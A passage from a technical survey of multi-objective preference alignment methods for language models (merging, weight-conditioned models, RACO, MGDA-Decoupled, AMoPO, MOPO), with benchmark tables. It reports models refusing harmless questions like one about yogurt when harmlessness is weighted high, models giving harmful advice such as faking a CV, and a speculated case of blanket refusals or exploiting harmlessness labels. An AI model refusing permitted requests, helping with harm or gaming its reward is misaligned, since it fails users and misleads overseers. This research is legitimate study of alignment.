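If merging fails because a network's outputs are not linear in its parameters, one remedy is to train a linear version of the network. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, does this by replacing the network with its first-order approximation around the starting parameters θ₀:

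$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + J(x)\,\Delta\theta$$

The matrix J(x) contains the rate at which each output changes with each parameter. DPO then trains only the update Δθ. Because the approximation is linear, the effects of two updates on the outputs add up exactly.

Erdogan trained one update for helpfulness on UltraFeedback and another for verbosity on HelpSteer2, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model, 6,000 pairs per objective and β = 0.01. He compared the merged updates with ordinary DPO models merged in the same way. The most informative sweep kept the helpfulness coefficient at 1 and raised the verbosity coefficient from 0 to 5.

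The table reports accuracy and reward-model scores. Accuracy is the share of held-out helpfulness pairs for which the model assigns a higher average log-probability per token to the preferred response. The reward model scored one generated answer to each of 100 prompts for helpfulness and verbosity, listed in that order. Lower verbosity is better.

| Verbosity coefficient | Ordinary DPO, accuracy | Ordinary DPO, scores | Tangent space, accuracy | Tangent space, scores |
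|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.8% | 51.3 / 49.5 | 78.5% | 51.8 / 55.1 |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 51.1 / 49.4 | 79.7% | 54.2 / 58.8 |
| 1 | 41.9% | 50.9 / 50.1 | 79.2% | 56.6 / 59.7 |
| 1.5 | 45.0% | 50.1 / 46.9 | 78.0% | 57.1 / 57.3 |
| 2 | 44.0% | 39.2 / 24.4 | 77.3% | 55.8 / 51.7 |
| 3 | 44.7% | 33.3 / 12.0 | 76.0% | 51.7 / 37.1 |
| 5 | 44.9% | 33.1 / 10.0 | 73.9% | 44.7 / 20.6 |

As the coefficient rises from 1.5 to 2, the ordinary merged DPO models lose 11 points of helpfulness and 22 points of verbosity, while the tangent-space models change much more gradually. The tangent-space models are also more helpful at similar verbosity. With a coefficient of 4.5, the tangent-space model scores 46.6 for helpfulness and 24.3 for verbosity. The ordinary merge at 2 has almost the same verbosity but scores 39.2 for helpfulness.

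A coefficient above 1 is not an objective weight. In the formula for soups, coefficients of 1 and 2 correspond to weights of one third and two thirds with β divided by 3. Raising a coefficient above 1 therefore changes the balance between objectives and weakens the constraint from the reference model, which was already weak at β = 0.01. Erdogan tried these values because verbosity was hard to reduce. Neither method clearly reduced it with coefficients up to 1.

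In a finer sweep of ordinary DPO, accuracy falls from 78 per cent at a coefficient of 0.1 to 45 per cent at 0.3, well within the usual range, while the helpfulness of the generated answers hardly changes. A developer looking only at generated answers would place the threshold for damage above 1.5.

Some of the generated-answer scores are also inconsistent. The DPO model with coefficients of 1 and 0 appears in three sweeps, with helpfulness scores of 31.5, 50.5 and 51.3. Greedy decoding should give the same answers each time, so small differences in these scores are unreliable. The large drop at a coefficient of 2 is more credible because the scores stay low at every higher coefficient. The learning rate was also five times higher for the ordinary helpfulness model, so linearity may not explain the whole difference between the two methods.

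Training takes longer with this method, about 3.5 hours per objective compared with 2.5. Erdogan concludes that more experiments are needed to establish a consistent improvement over ordinary merging.

### COS-DPO gives the model the weight as an input

Unlike merging, a weight-conditioned model is trained on intermediate weights, but it uses the same parameters for all of them. *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) starts from loss weighting and draws a new random weight at each training step. The model receives this weight as an input, and the same weight multiplies the two DPO losses. After training, a user can change the weight without changing any parameters.

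A language model takes tokens as input, so the objective weights must be converted into a form it can use. Ren and colleagues put eight trainable vectors in front of the prompt, where they act like extra words. A small network turns the weights into a mask, a grid of numbers that multiplies these vectors entry by entry, so different weights give the same prompt a slightly different prefix.

Users can also adjust beta after training. The DPO loss depends on beta and *d* only through their product, so doubling beta halves the best value of *d*. Taking an equal average of the trained and reference models' log-probabilities also halves *d*, so it approximates a model trained with twice the beta. In general, to multiply beta by *c*, users give the trained model a share of 1/*c* in the average and the reference model the rest. This is exact only if training has reached the optimum.

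That adjustment changes beta by the same factor for every objective. The temperature extension (temperature is another name for beta) instead gives each objective its own beta, and the model takes these values as inputs along with the weights. Ren and colleagues tested the extension only on ranking web pages, not on language models. Networks with two layers gave irregular fronts, while networks with five layers gave fronts that moved as expected.

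For language models, they compared three methods on PKU-SafeRLHF at 11 weights. They measured hypervolume, here the area between a front and a fixed point worse than every result on that front, so larger is better. The times are for eight A100 GPUs.

| Method | Training runs | Hypervolume, GPT-2 | Hypervolume, Alpaca-7B | Training time, Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting | 11 | 0.1767 | 0.1687 | 26.2 hours |
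| DPO soup | 2 | 0.1840 | 0.1427 | 4.8 hours |
| COS-DPO | 1 | 0.1942 | 0.1689 | 2.4 hours |

The saving in time is large and follows from the number of runs. The evidence on quality is weaker. These fronts show DPO losses on held-out pairs, and the untrained reference model has a loss of 0.69 on both objectives. With the fixed point at (1.1, 1.1), that model has a hypervolume of 0.166. On Alpaca-7B, loss weighting and COS-DPO improved on this by only about 0.003, and the soup did worse than the untrained model. The experiment also did not score generated answers, so it is unclear how much difference a user would notice when changing the weight.

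Ren and colleagues left MODPO out of this comparison because its training was unstable when a weight was close to zero, a problem that dividing by *w* can cause. They suspect their prefix also interfered with MODPO.

### MO-ODPO writes the weight in the prompt

A simpler way to feed in the weight is to write it as text. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MO-ODPO, which puts a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" before each prompt. The method is online, meaning that the model itself writes both responses in each pair, which are then labelled using the weighted totals. The pairs therefore change as the model changes, and developers do not need a dataset with labels for every objective.

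Gupta and colleagues trained versions of Google's PaLM 2 for helpful and harmless dialogue and for summarising forum posts. MO-ODPO produced a better front than prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning, a method based on supervised fine-tuning, and soups of models trained with reinforcement learning. Soups of online DPO models scored higher on each single objective but gave worse compromises between the two, because each specialist model in the soup did badly on the other objective.

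The fronts came from the same reward models that guided training, so Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the answers. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15 per cent higher than those of the other methods. In one published example, a user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. MO-ODPO warns against it and lists the risks at a helpfulness weight of 0.8, and refuses at 0.2. At 0.8, the prompt-conditioned model trained by reinforcement learning gives advice on faking a CV. A single example cannot show how common such answers are, but it shows that a model can give harmful advice when helpfulness has a high weight.

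How training drew the weights mattered. Gupta and colleagues sampled them from a Dirichlet distribution, which has a concentration parameter for each objective. With two objectives, setting both parameters to 1 makes every balance equally likely. Lower values favour extreme weights, and higher values favour balanced ones.

For dialogue, too many extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but not both at once. For summaries, too many balanced weights produced nearly the same scores at every weight. The best values were 1.0 for dialogue and 0.7 for summaries. Developers who use a weight-conditioned model may therefore avoid training a separate model for each set of objective weights but still have to tune the distribution of weights.

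### An adversary that chooses the weights for training

Lee and colleagues try to remove this tuning with MAESTRO, which adjusts the distribution during training. It also writes the weights in the prompt, but uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Each round has two steps:

1. The model answers eight prompts with weights drawn from the current Dirichlet distribution. An adversary then shifts the distribution towards the weights with the lowest weighted scores.
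2. The model answers 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution and learns from the weighted rewards.

The adversary uses each answer's approximate rank within the batch, so an objective with larger numbers does not dominate. The adversary changes only how often the model is trained on each weight, so when a user asks for 80 per cent harmlessness, the reward still gives harmlessness a weight of 0.8.

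In tests with fixed distributions, strongly balanced weights were the best of three choices for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs. Lee and colleagues also compared MAESTRO with other methods on BeaverTails, using five random seeds. For harmlessness and helpfulness, its hypervolume was 10.6, compared with 9.5 for Bone Soups and 8.8 for ordinary soups. At the weight where each method did worst, MAESTRO's weighted score was 0.76 and that of Bone Soups was 0.41. Training MAESTRO took 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for 11 separate models.

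MAESTRO's results were less favourable on summaries. Its hypervolume was almost the same as that of Bone Soups (1.48 and 1.47), and Bone Soups scored better at the worst-served weight. The summary objectives conflict only weakly, so the adversary has little to exploit.

A model's weighted score can be low at some weights even when more training there would not raise it. Suppose the best attainable results are (10, 0), (0, 10) and mixtures of the two. The best weighted score is then 10 at either extreme but only 5 at equal weights. An adversary that picks the weights with the lowest score would keep choosing equal weights even if the model could not improve there. Comparing each score with the best attainable score at the same weights would avoid this, but finding those best scores could require the separate training runs that the method is meant to replace.

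The reward models set another limit, because a model can follow the weight exactly and still behave badly if the objective itself is wrong. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, models from every method refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, when the harmlessness weight was high. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second reward model gave them low ones.

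### When changing the weight changes little

Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce MO-ODPO. No usable code existed, so they wrote their own implementation and trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA on two pairs of BeaverTails objectives. They tried several learning rates, betas and weight distributions, but the fronts stayed collapsed. Further passes through the data, up to four, improved the scores slightly but did not spread them out, so a user would have noticed little difference after changing the weight.

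Their explanation starts from the labels, which show only the order of the two weighted totals. If one response is better on both objectives, it gets the preferred label at every weight, and the pair contains no information about how the weight should change the answer. If the responses are better on different objectives, with reward gaps of g₁ and g₂, the label changes at

$$w = \frac{|g_2|}{|g_1|+|g_2|}$$

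The front can therefore widen only if the starting model already writes answers that differ in both directions. The rewards also need similar scales. If two answers differ by 0.3 on one reward and −0.03 on the other, the preference label changes at a weight of 0.09 on the first reward and stays the same for every higher weight. Gupta and colleagues trained all the parameters of a larger model for longer and got a wide front. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the collapse as a property of their own setting, not of MO-ODPO in general.

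Their other measurements only partly fit this explanation. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked most of the starting model's response pairs in opposite orders, so many labels probably did depend on the weight. The differences may have been too small to teach the model much, or one reward may still have varied more than the other after rescaling. MAESTRO produced a wide front from the same base model with the same kind of adapter, so the network could represent a range of behaviour. But MAESTRO's prompt explains what each objective means, and removing that explanation narrowed its front. Running MO-ODPO with the same prompt would help to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the loss.

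A collapsed front could also mean that the objectives hardly conflict, so one model works for every weight. To check which is true, a developer can train two ordinary models near the ends of the range, for example at 0.1 and 0.9, and compare them with the conditioned model at the same weights. If the answers differ widely between the two ordinary models but not between the conditioned model's two settings, the conditioned model has not learned to use the weight.

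## Can training balance the objectives by itself?

In a weight sweep, each model keeps the same objective weight throughout training. Other methods recalculate each objective's influence during training, using the gradients, the model's own probabilities or the prompt. This can help an objective that lags behind, but the finished model may no longer reflect the trade-off the user asked for.

### RACO corrects the weighted gradient

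RACO, the method from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, needs preference pairs for every objective but no reward model. Each training step works as follows:

1. Find the direction of fastest improvement for each objective's DPO loss on the current batch.
2. Add these directions, multiplied by the user's weights. Loss weighting would take this weighted step and stop here.
3. Look at all steps whose distance from the weighted step is at most *c* times its length. Among these, find the one that does most for whichever objective improves least. It equals the weighted step plus a correction, which is itself a mixture of the objectives' directions.
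4. Clip the mixture, so that no objective's share in it exceeds the user's weight for that objective. Then rescale the correction to its full length.
5. Take the corrected step.

The constant *c* is at least 0 and below 1, and when *c* is 0 the method is ordinary loss weighting. Without the clipping, the method is the same as an existing one, conflict-averse gradient descent.

In the earlier example of gradient conflict, the objectives improve fastest in the directions (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). With weights of 0.8 on objective 1 and 0.2 on objective 2, the weighted step is (0.68, 0.16), which has length 0.70.

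If *c* is 0.4, the correction has a length of 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.28. Objective 2 does worse, so the whole correction goes in its direction, which gives 0.28 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−0.17, 0.22). The corrected step, (0.51, 0.38), improves objective 1 by 0.51 and leaves objective 2 almost unchanged. The table gives the effect on objective 1, then on objective 2, at three weights.

| Weight on objective 1 | Loss weighting | RACO, c = 0.4 |
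|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.20 / +0.20 | +0.28 / +0.28 |
| 0.8 | +0.68 / −0.28 | +0.51 / 0.00 |
| 0.95 | +0.92 / −0.52 | +0.70 / −0.15 |

At a weight of 0.5, the correction points the same way as the weighted step and only makes it 40 per cent longer. At 0.95, it offsets most, but not all, of the harm to objective 2. A *c* of 0.8 would let both objectives improve at 0.95, though objective 1 would gain only 0.48. The best *c* therefore depends on how strongly the gradients conflict, and the researchers had to tune it. They used 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma model and 0.8 for base models.

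### Why RACO clips the correction

Without clipping, an objective with very little weight can make up most of the correction. The paper's example has two prompts with two responses each, and the objectives disagree about both pairs. Objective 1 has a weight of only 0.05 but accounts for 69 per cent of the unclipped correction. The correction then points partly against the weighted step, and the weighted loss falls more slowly.

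Training starts with losses of 1.41 on objective 1 and 0.41 on objective 2, listed in that order in the table. Clipping reduces objective 1's share from 0.69 to 0.05 and leaves objective 2's at 0.31, so the correction now mostly favours objective 2.

| Update | After 1 step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting | 1.47 / 0.37 | 2.87 / 0.06 |
| Correction without clipping | 1.39 / 0.39 | 1.77 / 0.19 |
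| Correction with clipping (RACO) | 1.51 / 0.33 | 2.19 / 0.12 |

Only the unclipped correction improves both objectives on the first step. RACO's first step harms objective 1 more than loss weighting does. The clipped correction is almost parallel to the weighted step, so it mainly makes the step nearly twice as long. By our calculation, a plain weighted step of the same length would give losses of 1.53 and 0.33, almost the same as RACO's, so in this case clipping removes nearly all of the correction's protection for objective 1.

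The weighted loss has a single minimum in this example, with losses of 3.00 and 0.05, and all three updates can converge only there. Loss weighting has almost reached this minimum after 100 steps. RACO's lower loss on objective 1 at that point is therefore temporary, and how long it lasts depends on when training stops.

Clipping helped Qwen3-4B separate preferred from rejected summaries better on both objectives when it was trained on the summary task described earlier, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Without clipping, the lower-weighted objective got a large share of the correction. The benefit of clipping was largest at weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and smaller near 0.5, where it took effect less often.

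### RACO's results on helpfulness and harmlessness

The researchers also tested RACO on BeaverTails, using Qwen and Gemma models with about four billion parameters. They trained a base version and an instruction-tuned version of each, and compared RACO with loss weighting and with an adaptive method called AMoPO. GPT-5.1 judged the answers, with instructions to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

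At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53 and 77 per cent of comparisons for every model and baseline. At weights of 0.5 and 0.2, it won less than half in three of the eight match-ups. The reported percentages closely match fractions of 166, which suggests that each match-up had about 166 comparisons. If so, 77 per cent is a clear win, but 53 per cent is not distinguishable from a tie.

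In one published example, three models trained with a helpfulness weight of 0.8 respond to a user who plans to break another person's bicycle brakes. The AMoPO model called it a great plan, the loss-weighted model advised against it but misread the situation, and the RACO model told the user not to do it. A high helpfulness weight risks responses like the AMoPO model's, but we cannot tell from one selected example how often each method avoids them.

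As on the summary task, some of RACO's advantage may come from taking longer steps. For the base models, where *c* is 0.8, its steps can be up to 80 per cent longer.

### MGDA-Decoupled favours objectives that lag behind

Unlike RACO, MGDA-Decoupled takes no weights from the user. Vári-Kakas and colleagues based it on the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which searches for a step that improves every objective. MGDA finds the shortest mixture of the objectives' gradients. If this mixture is not zero, a small step along it improves all the objectives.

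A weakness of MGDA is that it gives most influence to objectives with small gradients, and an objective may have a small gradient because it is already close to its best value. MGDA-Decoupled changes the calculation:

1. Compute the loss *L*ᵢ and its gradient for each objective.
2. Divide each gradient by its loss.
3. Find the coefficients γᵢ that make the mixture of these scaled gradients as short as possible:

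$$\min_{\gamma}\;\Big\|\sum_i \gamma_i\,\frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_i}{\mathcal{L}_i}\Big\|, \qquad \gamma_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \gamma_i = 1$$

4. Apply the coefficients to the original gradients and take the step.

MGDA-Decoupled gives a large coefficient to an objective with a large loss and a small gradient, because that objective is probably far from its minimum. In the earlier two-parameter problem, the second objective has a much larger gradient at the start. By our calculation, MGDA-Decoupled begins with coefficients of 0.91 for the first objective and 0.09 for the second, and both losses fall. Equal weights would raise the first loss at this point.

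The original MGDA never reaches the solution. Near the circle where the second loss is zero, that loss has almost no gradient, so the shortest mixture gives it a coefficient near 1 and training stalls. MGDA-Decoupled avoids this because the second loss shrinks faster than its gradient near the circle, so the scaled gradient grows and the coefficient falls. A version that scales every gradient to the same length, as *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) does for reinforcement learning, took 319 steps to reach the solution, while MGDA-Decoupled took 265.

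Another strength is that near-duplicate objectives do not outweigh the rest. Under equal weights they did, in the earlier example with four objectives in the direction (1, 0) and one in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). If all the losses are equal, the shortest mixture is (0.2, 0.4) whether there are four copies of the first direction or one, and it improves every objective by 0.2.

However, MGDA-Decoupled does not always improve every objective. The guarantee applies to the mixture of scaled gradients, but the method steps along a mixture of the original ones. If objective 1 in this example has a loss of 0.2 and objective 2 has a loss of 0.6, the coefficients are 0.21 and 0.79. The step then improves objective 2 by 0.67 and worsens objective 1 by 0.27. For these two directions, the step worsens the objective with the smaller loss whenever the other loss is more than about 1.5 times as large. That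 may be acceptable if the aim is to help the lagging objective.

The results on language models are modest. In the UltraFeedback experiment described earlier, with GPT-4o as the judge, MGDA-Decoupled raised the overall net win rate of Gemma-2-2b by 2.3 percentage points over the reference model, and it was the only method with a statistically significant gain. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, every method produced a significant gain. MGDA-Decoupled had the largest overall gain, 4.7 points, but the version with equal-length gradients did better on three of the four objectives.

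Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger gains for objectives that conflict more, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but did not test this. They also point out that a large beta (theirs was 0.5) pulls all the gradients towards the reference model, which weakens conflicts.

### AMoPO draws its weights at random

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, avoid reward models and the reference model. In place of DPO's log-ratios, AMoPO uses the average log-probability per token of each response. It trains on three objectives from HelpSteer2: helpfulness, correctness and instruction-following. Each step has four parts:

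1. For each objective, add a description of the objective and a score to the prompt.
2. Calculate the mean and variance of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens in the two responses.
3. Draw a number for each objective from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. Take the exponential of each number and divide by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Multiply each objective's loss by its weight, add the results and update the model.

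The method gives more weight to objectives on which the model is more confident. This is close to the opposite of MGDA-Decoupled, which favours objectives that are far from their best value.

In practice the average weights are probably close to equal. For example, if the mean token probabilities were 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, the weights without random variation would be 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. As with listwise mixing, random variation around equal weights mostly averages out over many steps.

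In the algorithm as Liu, Ruan and colleagues write it, the same response is the preferred one for every objective. The weights therefore affect only how strongly the model learns from each version of the prompt. Objective weights are mainly meant to determine which response is preferred when the objectives conflict, and these weights cannot do that.

AMoPO did well on general benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, Qwen2.5-14B won 63.9 per cent of comparisons when trained with AMoPO and 55.7 per cent when trained with MODPO. The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 28.5 per cent over the other methods, but this falls to about 9.5 per cent without ORPO, a very weak baseline.

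To see how much the random weights contribute, Liu, Ruan and colleagues replaced them with fixed equal weights. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, then on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests.

| Model | Equal weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.6% / 65.2% | 58.5% / 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.6% / 72.8% | 63.9% / 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.3% / 88.4% | 69.3% / 92.0% |
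| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.1% / 43.6% | 55.0% / 56.2% |

The weights made almost no difference for the two smaller Qwen models. Using total log-probabilities instead of per-token averages lowered the 7B model's AlpacaEval 2 result by 18 points, so most of AMoPO's advantage there comes from parts of the loss other than the weights. The gain for Llama is much larger, and is hard to explain if the weights are nearly equal on average. Repeated runs with different seeds would show whether it is due to chance.

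### Preference Orchestrator predicts weights from the prompt

A request for a poem and a question about medicines may call for different weights. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a small network, called an adapter, to predict suitable weights from the prompt alone:

1. Take prompts from an existing preference dataset, each with its preferred response.
2. Score each preferred response with one reward model per objective.
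3. Convert the scores into target weights that add up to 1, by dividing each score by a temperature τ, taking the exponential and dividing by the total.
4. Train the adapter to predict the target weights from the prompt.
5. Use the predicted weights when training the language model.

The idea is that people preferred a response because it balanced the objectives well for that prompt, so its scores should indicate how to weight them. If a response scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and τ is 1, the target weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

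This step has a serious weakness because preference pairs fix only the differences between rewards. Adding 2 to every harmlessness score would reverse the target weights to 0.27 and 0.73 without changing any preference. Developers therefore have to put the scores on a common scale first, and their choice of scale partly determines the weights. A high score may also mean only that the objective is easy to meet. For example, almost any answer to a question about baking is harmless, so a high harmlessness score there doesn't justify giving harmlessness most of the weight.

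Liu, Xu and colleagues tested the adapter with reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback, using Qwen2.5-7B. The win rate on Arena-Hard was 63.5 per cent with predicted weights, 44.2 per cent with fixed equal weights and 49.0 per cent with ordinary DPO. A model with no preference training scored 48.5 per cent, more than the model with fixed weights, so some of the 19-point gain from predicted weights may come from a poorly tuned baseline.

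They also used supervised fine-tuning to train a model that takes the weights in its prompt. With equal weights, it scored 0.57 on harmlessness and 2.10 on helpfulness. A similar method that drew random preferences during training scored 0.34 and 2.00. The comparison only partly tests the adapter, because the other method put target reward scores in the prompt instead of weights.

The paper's theorem is meant to show that predicted weights bring the trained model closer to the ideal model than fixed weights do. As printed, it proves only a lower bound on each method's shortfall. Even if that bound is small for predicted weights, their actual shortfall could be large.

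Liu, Xu and colleagues used DPO only as a baseline, so the adapter's effect on DPO training is unknown. In theory, the adapter could work with MODPO. The KL-penalised problem has a separate solution for each prompt, so *w* can vary between prompts without changing the derivation. But the adapter would have to avoid very small values of *w*, because MODPO divides by *w*.

### Do these methods override the user's trade-off?

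With a fixed weight, developers know which weighted problem the model was trained to solve. The main objection to adaptive methods is that this knowledge can be lost. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) points out that methods searching for a common direction of improvement do not determine which trade-off suits a particular preference. If a hospital asks for a 90 per cent weight on safety and training produces a balanced compromise, the model may be good by some general standard but still not make the trade-off the hospital wanted.

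| Method | What changes during training | What the developer sets | Role of the user's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACO | A correction to the weighted step | Weights, *c*, beta | Starting point for every step |
| MGDA-Decoupled | Each objective's coefficient | Objectives, beta | None |
| AMoPO | Random weights for each batch | Objectives, prompt descriptions, beta | None |
| Preference Orchestrator | Weights for each prompt | Reward models, τ | Optional, in the version that reads weights |

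RACO addresses this question most directly. It keeps the corrected step within a set distance of the step that the user's weights alone would give, and training can converge only where the gradient of the user's weighted loss is zero. Its clipping is meant to stop any objective from getting more influence than the user gave it.

These protections are limited. Clipping limits an objective's share of the correction, but the rescaling that follows can restore it. In the first RACO example, with a weight of 0.95 on objective 1, the correction consists entirely of objective 2's direction, so clipping and rescaling leave the correction unchanged, and objective 2's share of the whole step rises from 5 to 31 per cent. The convergence result also assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches. In addition, a neural network can have many points where the gradient is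 zero.

The BeaverTails results show a mild case of this. At high harmlessness weights, RACO's models were slightly less harmless but much more helpful than the baselines' models. Many users would welcome that trade-off, but someone who chose a harmlessness weight of 0.8 to get the safest model would not.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues accept the limitation for MGDA-Decoupled. They distinguish between moving closer to the Pareto front and choosing a position along it, and their method is meant to do only the first. They used equal weights as the baseline because their four objectives had no natural ranking.

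*Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) multiplies each gradient by the user's weight before running MGDA. This would not solve the problem, because MGDA makes the *weighted* improvements equal when the shortest mixture includes both gradients. An objective with a weight of 0.8 would then improve only a quarter as fast as one with a weight of 0.2, the reverse of what the user wanted. An earlier method, EPO, first brings the losses into the proportions that the user specified and then reduces them together.

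AMoPO has no setting for a user's preference. Liu, Ruan and colleagues say that developers can replace the random draw with another rule. Fixed weights would restore some control, but the method would no longer be adaptive. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* appears to have used fixed weights, since it reports AMoPO results at specific weights.

In the version of Preference Orchestrator where the model's prompt includes the weights, users can supply their own, and the adapter's prediction is only a default for people who have no preference. In the reinforcement-learning version, training uses the predicted weights, and users cannot change them afterwards.

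Two papers outside DPO show other ways to limit the problem. *MATO* (2026) adjusts the weights as the model generates text, giving more weight to neglected objectives, and a parameter controls how far the weights can move from the user's original choice. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers two methods for online reinforcement learning. One keeps the user's weights and gives larger rewards when training extends the Pareto front. The other adjusts the weights when the user has stated no preference.

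There are also reasons to let the weights change during training. Users care about how a model behaves, and a weight such as 0.8 describes that poorly when the rewards have different scales or the model learns one objective much faster than the others. Keeping exactly to a badly chosen weight then has little value. But this argument supports adaptive weights only if someone checks the resulting scores against what the user wanted. Otherwise the algorithm chooses the trade-off, possibly without anyone noticing.

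### Extreme weights remain untested

No published language-model result shows whether any of the four methods prevents sharp losses when one DPO objective has very little weight. RACO comes closest, with tests at five weights from 0.2 to 0.8. On summaries, its advantage in quality and faithfulness was largest at the ends of that range, which is encouraging. The only test outside the range is the example with two prompts and a weight of 0.05, where RACO's first step harmed the low-weight objective more than loss weighting did.

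The other methods were not designed for such a test. MGDA-Decoupled and AMoPO have no weight to set. Liu, Xu and colleagues plot results for several user weights, but their numerical comparisons use equal weights. They also trained none of their adaptive models with DPO.

A useful experiment would train models with RACO and with loss weighting on PKU-SafeRLHF at helpfulness weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.95, using several seeds, with and without clipping, and compare the models at equal KL divergence. It would also continue some runs well past the usual stopping point. If RACO's advantage shrinks as both methods approach the same weighted optimum, as it must in the two-prompt example, then the length of training affects the balance between the objectives, in addition to the chosen weights.

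## Can limits or better-chosen pairs replace the weight?

A developer can train several models with different weights and pick the most helpful one whose average cost is below 6. The weight is then used only to produce candidates, and the choice between them depends on the cost limit. A limit like this can also be built into training, so that a single run maximises helpfulness while keeping harmlessness above a minimum. Another approach keeps the ordinary DPO loss but changes the preference pairs, so that the preferred response is a better compromise between the objectives or is better on all of them.

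### MOPO puts a floor under the other objectives

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, introduce a method called MOPO, which is unrelated to MODPO despite the similar name. The developer chooses one primary objective and sets a floor *b* for each of the others. With two objectives, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big(p_1(y)\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big(p_2(y)\big) \ge b$$

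Here p₁(y) and p₂(y) are the probabilities that response *y* beats a random response from the data on objective 1 and on objective 2. MOPO needs preference labels for every objective but no reward models. Like loss weighting, MOPO barely distinguishes a harmful response from a catastrophic one if both lose nearly every comparison.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to give the floor a multiplier λ. The multiplier rises while objective 2 is below its floor and falls towards zero while it is above. For any given λ, the best model is

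$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p_1(y)+\lambda\,p_2(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is also the solution of a weighted-sum problem with a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on objective 1 and a beta of β/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, for example, the two objectives have equal weights and beta is halved. MOPO still uses a weight, but calculates it from the floor during training.

In the ideal case, then, a sweep over both the weight and beta would find every compromise that a floor can reach. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that methods based on a single combined reward cannot recover the whole Pareto front, but their proof covers methods that merge parameters, which MODPO does not do. In their toy experiment, each set of weighted labels uses a single weight, so it can give only one compromise.

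### What a floor prevents

The practical advantage of a floor is that it holds when the developer has misjudged the rewards. In the worked pair, response A is more helpful than B by 1 and less harmless by 2. The reference model writes each equally often, and β is 0.1. If the developer allows average harmlessness to fall at most 0.4 below that of a model that always writes B, the model can write A at most 20 per cent of the time.

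The table compares this floor with a fixed helpfulness weight of 0.6 when the helpfulness gap turns out to be larger than expected.

| Helpfulness gap | Chance of A, weight of 0.6 | Chance of A, with the floor | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 20% | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 73% | 20% | 0.82 |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 20% | 1.57 |

Under the weighted sum, a large enough gain in helpfulness offsets any loss of harmlessness, and the model ends up writing A almost every time. With the floor, λ rises until it cancels the extra reward for helpfulness.

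A floor also avoids the sharp changes that come from adjusting the weight. In this example, increasing the weight from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the chance of A from 12 to 73 per cent. Lowering the floor by 0.1 raises the chance of A by 5 percentage points, because the developer sets the score directly.

In the first row, the weighted sum gives a safer model because a floor gives no credit for harmlessness beyond the required level. A developer who wants as much safety as possible could make harmlessness the primary objective and set a floor for helpfulness instead.

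Some floors are impossible to meet. If the developer required harmlessness to be 0.1 higher than always writing B achieves, no mixture of A and B would meet the floor, and the multiplier would rise for as long as training continued. At λ = 9, the weight on helpfulness is 0.1 and beta is a tenth of its original value, so the model gives up most of its helpfulness and is held less closely to the reference model. In a real model we would expect blanket refusals, or answers that exploit mistakes in the harmlessness labels. If the multiplier keeps growing while the score stays below the floor, the developer should lower the floor or look for better responses to train on.

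A floor on an average also does not guarantee anything about individual answers. A model could meet a requirement to refuse 98 per cent of dangerous requests while complying with every request on one topic that makes up the other 2 per cent. Preventing this would take a separate floor for each topic.

### How MOPO sets and updates its floors

Agnihotri and colleagues prove that the solution, if one exists, is Pareto-optimal when the floors are high enough. Checking their condition requires points on the front that the developer does not yet have, so the practical version sets floors from the model's own progress:

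1. Make a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the score on each objective that has a floor.
2. Raise λ for objectives below their floors and lower it for the others.
3. Give each response in the dataset an importance proportional to exp((p₁ + λp₂)/β).
4. Train the model to imitate the responses, with more important ones counting for more.
5. Every 500 steps, take the model from 500 steps earlier as the new reference model, and set each floor at 99.95 per cent of that model's own score.

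With their β of 0.08, a response that wins 10 percentage points more often on the primary objective is 3.5 times as important.

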